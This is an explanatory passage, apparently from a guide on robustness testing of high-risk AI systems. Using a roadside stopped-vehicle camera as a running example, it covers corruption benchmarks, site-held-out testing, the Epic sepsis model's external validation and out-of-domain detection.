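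Suppose the provider set a limit of 5 points for this test beforehand, stricter than its 7-point limit for real rain because a simulation leaves out some effects. The average drop over the four levels in the domain is (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 3.75 points, which passes, but the 8-point drop at level 4 fails.

The failure should count, because the ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing requires the provider to evaluate robustness "in each part of the domain" against its own threshold. The draft does not define a "part", so a provider could argue that all rain is one part and report the average drop. But that average depends on which levels the provider chose. If it added two levels of drizzle with a drop of half a point each, the average would fall to about 2.7 points, while the camera would still miss one vehicle in nine at the limit of its domain. Level 5 rain is outside the domain, so that result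 cannot fail the camera, but the control room should know about it.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

The five severity levels come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image classifiers. The corruptions fall into four groups:

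- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

With five severities each, this makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. The benchmark became known as ImageNet-C.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides objects more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of a reference model. For corruption *c*, with *E* as the error rate of the tested model and *R* as that of the reference model at severities 1 to 5, the corruption error is:

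CE(*c*) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, and lower scores are better. The reference model was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which scores 100% by definition. The paper notes that any other baseline could be used.

The camera's miss rates in simulated rain add up to 4 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 18 = 45. If a reference model misses twice as many vehicles at every level, its rates add up to 90, and the camera's corruption error is 45/90, or 50%. This figure includes level 5, which is outside the domain, so a provider that reports it in a conformity file should also give the figure for the first four levels, which here is 27/54, also 50%.

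Corruption error mixes accuracy with robustness. Suppose another reference model misses 20% of vehicles in clear weather and 21, 22, 24, 28 and 35% in rain. Rain adds a total of 30 percentage points to its miss rates, the same as for the camera. Yet the camera's corruption error against it is 45/130, or about 35%, only because the camera misses fewer vehicles in clear weather. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first. In this example, it gives 30/30 = 100%, meaning that the two models are equally robust.

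They concluded from their own results that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a later and much better classifier. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% would by itself suggest a clear gain in robustness, but its error rate on clean photographs was only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage shrank under corruption.

A second benchmark in the same paper tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same while an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, for instance as it tilts or gets brighter. The "flip probability" is the share of steps at which the answer changes. Measuring this would also be useful for the roadside camera, because a detection that comes and goes could switch the red cross on and off above moving traffic.

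### Where current models stand

Models have improved greatly on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, introduced in 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its image model, which learns without labels, scores 19.6 on this benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for the model's predecessor and 22.7 for the next best model listed.

ImageNet-C has also become easier for a reason unrelated to robustness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now learn from huge collections of web images, many of which are already noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, so ImageNet-C no longer tests these models on unfamiliar conditions. The paper introduces six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and compares 58 vision models with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people. This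 is good evidence that the strongest models can cope with some strange inputs, and that their ImageNet-C scores do not come only from having seen the corruptions before.

However, some mild changes still lower scores substantially. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models that answer questions about images, using 133 alterations that varied in kind and strength. On one set of questions, a strong change in brightness lowered the scores of nine of the models by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Resampling an image, which changes its resolution, was among the most harmful alterations, and the largest drop for any model was 34 points. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

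How severe a corruption looks to a person is a poor guide for providers deciding which tests matter. A software update that changes how a camera resizes its images may deserve a corruption test as much as rain does. Tests should also measure the drop in performance from the unaltered input. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the average drop from the mildest severity to the strongest, so its result omits any harm already done at the mildest level.

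Object detectors, which are closer to what the roadside camera uses, can still fail completely. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested three detectors of different designs, which each found 75% to 89% of the people in clean drone images. When simulated light fell to about 1/22 of normal, like a dim dusk, all three found nobody. In milder darkness, the few remaining detections are mostly in the right place, so an operator sees no misplaced boxes that would suggest a problem. As with the roadside camera in fog, the operator cannot tell from an empty result that the detector has failed.

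A test of the roadside camera should count false alarms as well as missed objects, because each false alarm closes a lane. Under simulated glare from water, one detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

Results on real weather are similar but harder to interpret. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. Performance fell by up to 63% at night. But the night scenes came from a different dataset than the daytime ones, so some of the drop may be due to differences in roads and cameras. Altered copies of the same scenes avoid this problem but include only the effects that somebody programmed.

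### Speech, tables and sensor signals

The same procedure works for other data once the provider has a suitable measure of severity. Many of the corruptions below are examples from the ISO/IEC draft or from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Type of data | Common corruptions | Possible measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Fog, low light, noise, blur, compression | Visibility in metres; loss of light in stops; blur relative to object size |
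| Speech | Street noise, chatter, wind, a poor microphone | Loudness of speech relative to noise, in decibels |
| Text | Typing errors, replaced words, added links | Share of characters or words changed |
| Tables | Missing values, wrong units, outdated entries | Share of fields affected |
| Sensor signals | Mains hum in heart recordings, ageing sensors, gaps | Strength of the hum; share of readings lost |

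When a provider tests how a system handles missing data in tables, it should reproduce the patterns of missing data it finds in real records as well as delete fields at random. The Spanish AI regulator's guide on robustness, AESIA (2025), describes a system that ranks employees for promotion and may hold less information about some of them than about others. The provider can delete random fields from complete records and measure how far each employee moves in the ranking. But gaps in real companies' records are rarely random. Employees who changed departments or took parental leave may be missing a whole year of appraisals, and a test that only deletes random fields would make the system look more robust than it will be for them.

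### Behavioural tests for text

Changes to text can't be measured with an instrument, as lighting can, and even a tiny change can reverse the meaning. Testers therefore specify how each change should affect the output. Tamponi and colleagues note that such changes can affect characters, words or sentences.

The best-known method is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 and the ISO/IEC draft uses as an example. Software alters many sentences and checks whether the system's output meets an expectation. Some changes, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a social media post, should not affect the output. Others should move it in a known direction. For example, adding a positive phrase to a product review should not lower the system's confidence that the review is positive by more than a set amount. The provider can then apply the failed-case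 rule to the results.

A perturbation test's pass criterion has to fit how the system is used. For CV-ranking software, requiring that a typing error never change an applicant's rank would be too strict, because a trivial change may swap two nearly equal applicants. If recruiters read only the top 20 CVs, a more useful test checks whether a typing error moves anyone into or out of the top 20. A directional test might add a relevant bookkeeping certificate to a CV and check that the applicant's rank does not drop.

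AESIA gives a worked example for a system that classifies reports as true or false. The greatest danger is that a keyword makes the system reject a true report, which then gets no proper attention. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports from its verification data, randomly changes 5% of the words in each using a broad list of Spanish words, and tests how sensitive the system is to these changes.

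The example is easy to copy, but it omits two things a provider needs. First, a random replacement can remove the word "not", which may change the correct answer, so somebody should read a sample of the altered reports and estimate how often this happens. Second, the example sets no pass limit. Suppose the provider tests 200 true and 200 false reports and allows changes in 5% of cases. If 12 true reports become "false" and 2 false ones become "true", the overall rate of 3.5% passes, but the 6% rate among true reports would fail the same limit. AESIA calls changes from true to "false" especially serious.

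Results like these apply only to texts close to the ones tested. AESIA suggests making these local tests as extensive as possible, which can also reveal parts of the domain where the system is much weaker than in neighboring parts.

### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary corruption tests are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose random sensor noise makes a camera miss a particular lorry one time in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random noise patterns has a 99% chance of seeing no failure.

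Statistical reliability methods, which come from engineering, search for rare failures in stages. One of them, multilevel splitting, could be used to search for failures to detect the lorry. The camera normally detects it with a score of 0.90, and the alarm needs at least 0.50.

1. The tester generates 1,000 random noise patterns and keeps the 100 that lower the score most, say to below 0.84.
2. The tester makes small random changes to these 100 patterns, rejecting any that bring the score back above 0.84, until there are 1,000 patterns again.
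3. The tester keeps the worst 100 of these and repeats the process.

If the worst 100 patterns fall below 0.50 in the sixth round, the estimated probability of a miss is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This might take tens of thousands of runs, while plain random sampling would need many millions for a precise estimate. The method also produces noise patterns that cause a miss, which engineers can study.

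The estimated probability will be wrong if real sensor noise is stronger than assumed or has a different pattern. It also applies to only one lorry in one clip, so the provider must repeat the procedure on many clips. If failures occur only in a small, isolated set of noise patterns, the search may never reach them. ISO/IEC therefore describe these methods as unable to give guarantees.

The draft also suggests looking at a model's uncertainty, and treats consistently confident outputs as a sign of robustness. But a camera system that confidently and wrongly reports an empty road in the dark would score well on this measure, so a provider can use it to supplement tests on labelled data but not to replace them.

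### What formal proofs add

A formal proof covers every input within its bounds, including those a random search could miss. If each pixel of an image can become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker, ten pixels alone allow 5^10, or almost ten million, combinations. A whole image allows far too many to test one by one.

One common method calculates with ranges instead of single values. In a tiny network, the detection score might be 2a − b, where a is a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is one between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the alarm triggers at 0.5 or above, this proves that the network will raise it for every input in those ranges.

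The method can also fail to prove something true. If a network subtracts a from itself, the answer is always 0, but a simple calculation with ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In a large network, this excess adds up until the ranges are too wide to be useful, so a failed proof is not evidence that the network is fragile.

A proof usually covers a narrow case. It might guarantee that slight noise will not hide one lorry in one clip, but the next clip needs its own proof. Rain has no exact mathematical boundary, so an engineer can only prove something about a simplified model of rain. A proof also cannot show that the original label was right. For its promotion example, AESIA assumes that no suitable formal method exists and combines statistical and empirical tests. For the camera, engineers could reasonably use proofs for small changes they can describe exactly, such as limited shifts in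 brightness, and corruption tests for weather.

### Adversarial inputs

A proof covers both accidental and deliberate changes within its bound. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to such inputs as in-domain robustness, because it defines robustness by whether performance holds, whatever caused the change. The AI Act separates the causes. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples among them. The same amount of noise may therefore fall under either paragraph, depending on whether it came from a cheap sensor or an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that corruption tests measure average performance, whereas adversarial tests measure the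 worst case. The two kinds of robustness overlap somewhat in practice. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, two image encoders that resist attacks also handled common corruptions better than other robust models did. But a provider cannot use a good corruption score as evidence under Article 15(5), because an attacker will not choose noise at random.

### Training for the test

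A provider can improve its score by training on the corruptions in the test or on similar ones, so removing only the exact test corruptions from the training data does not prevent this. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on images altered in simple ways and tested them on motion blur. None of the training images contained motion blur, but some models were trained on images that combined shifted copies of the same picture, which looks much like it. These models did far better than models trained on changes in colour. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the similarity between training and test alterations was strongly related to the error rate.

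They then built a new set of ten corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted it to be equally hard for a model with ordinary training. Popular training methods lost some or most of their advantage:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
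| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |

On ImageNet-C alone, AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. Training on altered images can produce some general robustness, especially if the alterations are varied, but a single benchmark is not enough to measure how much.

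Later studies found similar results. Li and colleagues trained a model on their own six distortions, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45% to 81%. They did this only to show that the task was solvable, and they warn against using the distortions for training because the benchmark would lose its value. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on mild darkness, the detectors found 6% to 19% of people in the strongest darkness, up from none. One detector got worse by more than 3 percentage points in 17 of 24 other conditions, while another improved on average.

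Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruptions like any other data and holding some back for the final test. The camera's developers might train on simulated rain streaks and sensor noise, while a separate team keeps dirty lenses and water drops for the assessment. The held-back corruptions must look different from the training ones, so a second kind of rain streak would add little. Once the developers have seen the results and changed the model in response, the team needs new corruptions for the next assessment.

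Rain is in the camera's domain, so a provider should still train on it if that makes the product work better in rain. The score in simulated rain is then evidence about rain, provided the clips are new. The held-back corruptions show how the camera might handle something the statement of conditions does not mention, such as a spider's web. An assessor should ask which alterations the developers used in training and interpret each score accordingly. A provider that bought a model someone else trained on images from the internet may be unable to answer, and should not describe common noise or blur as new to the model.

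Held-back corruptions are still simulated. The drone detector that gained most from training on simulated darkness found only 4 of the 759 people in 300 real night images, up from 2 before the training. The real images also showed different places.

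## Testing on data from new places, people and periods

A natural shift is a difference in data that nobody programmed, such as a move to another hospital, a new make of camera or a later year. It usually changes many things at once, whereas a corruption test changes only one or two. On a new motorway, the road surface may be paler, there may be more lorries, the roadside camera's mast may be shakier, and drivers may stop in different places when they break down.

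Good results on simulated corruptions are weak evidence of robustness to natural shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including simulated corruptions and newly collected photographs. Accurate models tend to do better under all conditions, so the researchers first worked out how well an ordinary model of a given accuracy does under each one. They called any accuracy above that level "effective robustness". For example, if ordinary models that score 80% on the old photographs usually score 70% on new ones, a model that scores 80% on the old and 73% on the new has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

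Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to new photographs collected by closely following the original process. It therefore accounts for about 6% of the differences between models in effective robustness to the new photographs. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none was consistently good. The camera's provider still needs its rain simulation to learn how the system performs in rain, but it needs footage from other roads to learn whether that performance holds outside the places already tested.

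### Holding out whole sites and periods

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle all the records and set some aside at random. Every site then appears in both the training set and the test set, so the model is tested on backgrounds it already knows. To test for natural shift, the provider instead keeps back everything from certain sources:

- Places: all footage from some motorways, or all CVs from some employers
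- Devices: all footage from one model of camera or lens
- People: all applications from the same person, so that nobody appears in both sets
- Periods: everything after a certain date, such as CVs from the latest six months

The statement of conditions of use determines which of these tests matter. A provider that intends to sell the camera to new road authorities must hold out some sites for testing. If it also expects to use the same model for three years, it should hold out data from the latest period too, although this covers only changes that happened before release.

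The effects of place and period can interact. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten data sets with natural shifts, includes satellite images that models must classify by land use. Accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images. A provider that tested new regions and new years separately would have missed this difference.

The provider then assigns each site as a whole to training, model selection or final testing. With 17 motorway sites, it might use ten for training, two for model selection and five for the final test.

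With fewer sites, the provider can use cross-validation, in which it trains the model several times and tests it each time on the data left out. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing describes versions that leave out single records or groups of records, but none that leaves out a whole site. The provider can adapt the method by treating each site as a group. The result then describes how well the training method works at new sites, but it is less direct evidence about the final model, which the provider will train on all the sites.

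### Keeping the baseline comparable

A model may score lower at a new site because the site is harder, so a lower score does not prove that the shift caused the drop. *WILDS* gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart even for a model trained there.

The fairest comparison therefore keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. The provider trains a second model on the same amount of data, including some from the new site, and tests both models on the same unused records. In the wheat example, the model trained only on other countries scored 49.6% and the one trained on a mixture scored 63.3%. This type of model could therefore do better on the same photographs, so most or all of the 13.7-point gap came from the shift.

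This comparison requires labelled data from the new site, which a provider may not have. Some of the gaps in *WILDS* come from the easier comparison between familiar and new sites:

| Task | Familiar data | New data or worst group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | Different test data |
| Identifying animals at new camera sites (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 | Different test data |
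| Finding wheat heads in new countries | 63.3% | 49.6% | Same test data |
| Recognising toxic comments | 92.2% average | 56.0% in the worst group | Average against worst group |

These gaps are not typical of all AI systems, because the researchers chose data sets in which the shift caused a large drop and left out others in which it did not. The collection shows that natural shifts can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

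### Reporting each group and the worst one

Average accuracy can hide poor performance for a group of people as well as under a particular condition. The moderation system in the table was 92% accurate on average, but among comments that mention certain religions or ethnic groups, it was right barely more than half the time on either the toxic or the harmless ones.

Suppose the provider tests the camera on 1,000 stopped vehicles at each of five held-out sites, and the road authority accepts a miss rate of up to 5%.

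| Site | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3.0% |
| B | 36 | 3.6% |
| C | 42 | 4.2% |
| D | 48 | 4.8% |
| E | 74 | 7.4% |
| All | 230 | 4.6% |

The average meets the limit and site E does not, so the provider should report all five rates.

The worst group score can be misleading when groups are small, because the smallest groups produce the most extreme scores by chance. Chance can also make a system look better than it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods of correcting models that do badly on minority groups. When developers had only a couple of examples from a minority group for choosing between models, they could pick a model that got those examples right by luck and then did much worse in the final test. A provider should give the number of cases beside each group's score and report any group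 with only a handful of cases as untested.

### Does a better model also do better elsewhere?

Testing at new sites is expensive, so a provider might hope that a high score on familiar data is enough. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) offers considerable support for this. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the results lay almost exactly on a line after a standard rescaling, so a model's score on familiar data predicted its score on new data. The line explained 98% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on satellite images from later years, and 88% on images of animals at new camera sites, where the researchers fitted it only to pre-trained models.

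Even then, accuracy on new data was usually lower, so the line is more useful to a provider for choosing between models than for supporting a claim about any one of them. The pattern also did not hold for identifying tumours at a new hospital, where models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Later work has weakened the rule further. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to recognise whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Across all these X-rays, models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on the new data (correlation 0.86). But on 55,000 of them, models that did better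 on familiar data tended to do worse (correlation −0.60). Although an algorithm had chosen these 55,000 by searching for a subset with this pattern, the pattern also held for models not used in the search. Random selections of X-rays did not show it.

The likely reason is that models rely on shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no reliable connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that is trained on images of cows mostly on grass and then labels any animal on grass a cow. A shortcut raises the score wherever the coincidence holds. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, most popular test collections do not include a shift that would break such coincidences, which would explain why the rule seemed so reliable.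 A provider that suspects a shortcut should therefore choose test sites where the coincidence fails, rather than add more farms with cows on grass.

Labelling errors can also reverse the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when models memorise wrongly labelled examples and the data contain many irrelevant features, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. More training data can make this worse.

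### Models pre-trained on very large data sets

Many providers now adapt a foundation model that someone else has trained on a huge and varied dataset. In tests by Taori and colleagues in 2020, extra training data was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were small. On the re-collected photographs, the best model trained on extra data lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the usual 8.6.

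Recent results still show gaps, though their size varies widely. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten foundation models for tissue images. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so each medical centre's images have a recognisable look. For each of 2,000 images, the researchers found the 50 others that a model treated as most similar, and counted how many showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same centre. In nine of the ten models, more of these images shared the centre than the cancer type. For one model, a simple classifier could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy. When predictions based on that model gave the wrong cancer type, the most similar image of the wrong type came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, against 20% by chance.

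*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting the colours and adjusting the models' internal representations did not remove the drop between centres.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites EarthShift, a satellite-image benchmark in which eight foundation models lost roughly 15% to 20% of their performance on new regions, sensors and periods. Models pre-trained on satellite images were no more robust than those pre-trained on ordinary photographs.

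Models for tabular data, which are closer to what many high-risk systems use, lost less performance in another test. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Models pre-trained on real tables lost about 0.02 on average, and a few models trained on other tables gained slightly. The loss was largest when predicting lead exposure in children from a different socioeconomic group and smallest when predicting voting in a different region.

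Web images have made common noise and blur familiar to models, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that these images may also contain a supposedly new test domain. The camera's provider can reduce this problem by testing on private footage it recorded after the foundation model's training ended.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves patients' chances. Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, offered hospitals a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. The company had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

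In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC in Epic's own documents | 0.76 to 0.83 |
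| AUC for whole hospital stays in Michigan | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 of 2,552 (67%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |

The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Among the sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

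The two AUC figures are not fully comparable. When the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis began within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, much closer to Epic's claim. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis, based partly on billing codes. The alert results do not depend on this comparison and would still have disappointed a hospital that expected early warnings.

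Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup, with a low alert threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. But the threshold was within the range that Epic recommended. A different threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms, but it could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Adapting the model itself to local patients might have helped. Ross (2022) later reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic was changing the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

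Later studies of the original model help explain the results. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested it at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. The result from any one hospital would therefore have been a poor guide to performance at the other eight.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the timing of a model's scores affected its measured performance in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model was no better than chance. The model seems to have learned partly from the doctors' reactions.

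A test at a new site can miss this kind of shortcut, because doctors order blood cultures for suspected sepsis in every hospital. Testers would have to check when each piece of information became available as well as where it came from. Local training doesn't remove the need for a local test, because it gives each hospital a slightly different model. Good results at one hospital are evidence that the training method can work, but not that it has worked at another.

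### Finding the cause of a drop

The camera missed 7.4% of stopped vehicles at site E. The provider should first compare results within each kind of weather. At familiar sites, the camera misses 3% of stopped vehicles in clear weather, 8% in rain and 20% in fog. If 60% of the vehicles at site E stopped in clear weather, 20% in rain and 20% in fog, the expected miss rate is 0.60 × 3% + 0.20 × 8% + 0.20 × 20% = 7.4%, which matches the measured rate. The camera therefore works as well at site E as at the familiar sites, and its overall miss rate is higher because site E has more fog. New training footage from site E would help little unless it made the camera better in fog generally, and the road authority may need another way to watch the road in fog.

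The same overall rate could have a different cause. If site E had the usual mix of weather but the camera missed 6.5% of vehicles in clear weather, the overall rate would again be 0.80 × 6.5% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 7.4%. The provider would then have to look for a cause other than the mix of weather.

| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of known conditions | Recalculate the expected rate with the new mix | Correct the expected frequencies; improve or replace the system in the weak condition |
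| Inputs that look different, such as images from a new lens | Film the same scenes with the old and new equipment | Correct the equipment settings, or train on the new kind of input |
| Different class frequencies | See whether miss and false-alarm rates hold while the share of real alarms changes | Adjust the alarm threshold |
| Different labelling | Have one team relabel clips from both sites without knowing their origin | Correct the labels; retrain if the new definition is the right one |
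| A shortcut | Remove or add the suspected feature and change nothing else | Collect examples without the coincidence and retrain |

Labels are a good place to start because they are easy to check, and inconsistent labels can make every other comparison misleading. Staff at the old sites might have counted a vehicle as stopped after ten seconds, while those at site E counted it after three. The camera would then appear to miss many vehicles at site E that had only paused. If the authority wants to know about short stops, the provider has to change the system. Otherwise, the provider only has to correct the labels.

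Testing for a shortcut requires a more specific guess about what the model learned. Perhaps nearly all the stopped vehicles in the training footage had their hazard lights on, and the model learned to rely on the flashing lights. The provider could film a parked test car with its hazard lights on and then off. If the camera detects the car only when the lights are on, it will also miss cars whose electrics have failed, and these are among the most likely to be stranded in the dark.

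Methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled new data cannot replace these checks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that they fail on groups where the data contain strong shortcuts. The provider therefore needs to label at least a sample of the data from each new site.

General-purpose training methods for robustness are not a reliable remedy either. In *WILDS*, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised accuracy on that group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. It worked because developers knew the groups in advance and had examples of each. At the new hospital, the same method scored 68.4%, slightly below the 70.3% of ordinary training. Once the provider has trained on footage from site E, it can no longer use site E as a new site for testing.

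### From five sites to a sixth

After these tests, the provider could truthfully write: "At five motorway sites that supplied no training footage, the camera missed 4.6% of 5,000 stopped vehicles, and 7.4% at the worst site." It should add the dates, the equipment and the results for each kind of weather. It could not claim on this evidence that the camera misses 4.6% of stopped vehicles on motorways in general.

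The 5,000 vehicles make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the provider treats them as one random sample, the margin of error is only about 0.6 points at 95% confidence, but that margin applies to the average of these five sites. For a prediction about a sixth site, the sample size is five, because the prediction depends on how much sites differ. The five miss rates have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A standard calculation that assumes rates follow a bell curve across sites gives a range of 0% to about 10% for the sixth. Testing more vehicles on the same five roads would hardly narrow this range.

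A simpler calculation doesn't need the bell curve. If somebody had picked all six sites at random from the same set of motorways, the sixth would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of them. To reduce the chance to one in 20, the provider would have to test 19 sites before the next one. But providers rarely choose sites at random. They test where a customer is willing to share footage, and such customers may also have better equipment and more careful staff.

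The provider can make a stronger argument if it understands why the sites differ. If fog explains the result at site E, the authority at the sixth site can combine the provider's rates for each kind of weather with its own incident records to get a useful forecast. This works only if the sixth site resembles the others in everything else that matters, such as mast height, lighting and lens. A tunnel entrance would be a new kind of place even if its weather were ordinary.

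The forecast also needs a local check before the camera starts to close lanes. The authority could close the road for a night, stage 30 stops with different vehicles and accept the camera if it misses no more than four. A camera that misses 30% of vehicles would fail this test about 97% of the time, while one that misses 4.6% would almost always pass. Thirty stops are too few to confirm a miss rate below 5%, and one night won't cover every kind of weather, but the test would probably reveal a camera that does not work at the site at all.

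## Detecting inputs outside the stated domain

Tests before installation cannot show which conditions a system will face on a given day. If fog forms, a contractor lowers the camera's mast, or a spider builds a web across the lens, somebody has to find out that the test results no longer apply. Recital 75 of the AI Act mentions safe interruption only as an example, but AESIA, in its non-binding guide, says a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain that follows from its intended purpose.

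Out-of-domain detection checks a single input, or the conditions at one moment. A slow change in the mix of inputs needs separate monitoring for drift, because each input may still look normal.

### Outside the limits, unfamiliar, or likely to be wrong

Engineers may call an input "out of domain" because it is outside the written limits, because it is unlike the data the model learned from, or because the model is likely to get it wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend a separate monitor for each. The answers can differ, as these examples for the roadside camera show:

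| What the camera films | Outside the written limits? | Unlike the training data? | Likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry 30 m away in rain of 11 mm/h, with similar clips in the training footage | Yes | No | No |
| A bus with a very unusual paint scheme on a clear day | No | Yes | No |
| A distant motorcycle in fog that the domain includes, with similar clips in the training footage | No | No | Yes |
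| A car behind thick smoke | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The provider's declared performance applies only within the domain's written limits. Likely errors matter most for safety, but checking for them directly in service would require knowing the right answer. Engineers therefore often look for unfamiliar inputs, hoping these are also the ones the model gets wrong.

The training data may not match the stated domain either. Dario and colleagues studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public data set were inside the operational design domain they used, and they removed the rest. An out-of-domain detector trained on the full set would have learned to treat the other 36% as normal, and would probably not have flagged similar images in flight.

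### Direct checks

A direct check compares a measured attribute with its written limit. The camera's software could read the light, rain and visibility sensors once a minute, average the rain over five minutes and compare each value with the table of limits. It also has to check combinations, because the domain includes rain and fog separately but not together. If a reading is missing, the software should assume the camera is outside its domain, since a broken sensor could otherwise leave a snowstorm undetected. The checks for CV-ranking software cover the file format, language and number of pages.

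Engineers can read such rules, test them just inside and just outside each limit, and explain every alarm. Dario and colleagues note that this makes the rules possible to verify and certify. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from this task because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain.

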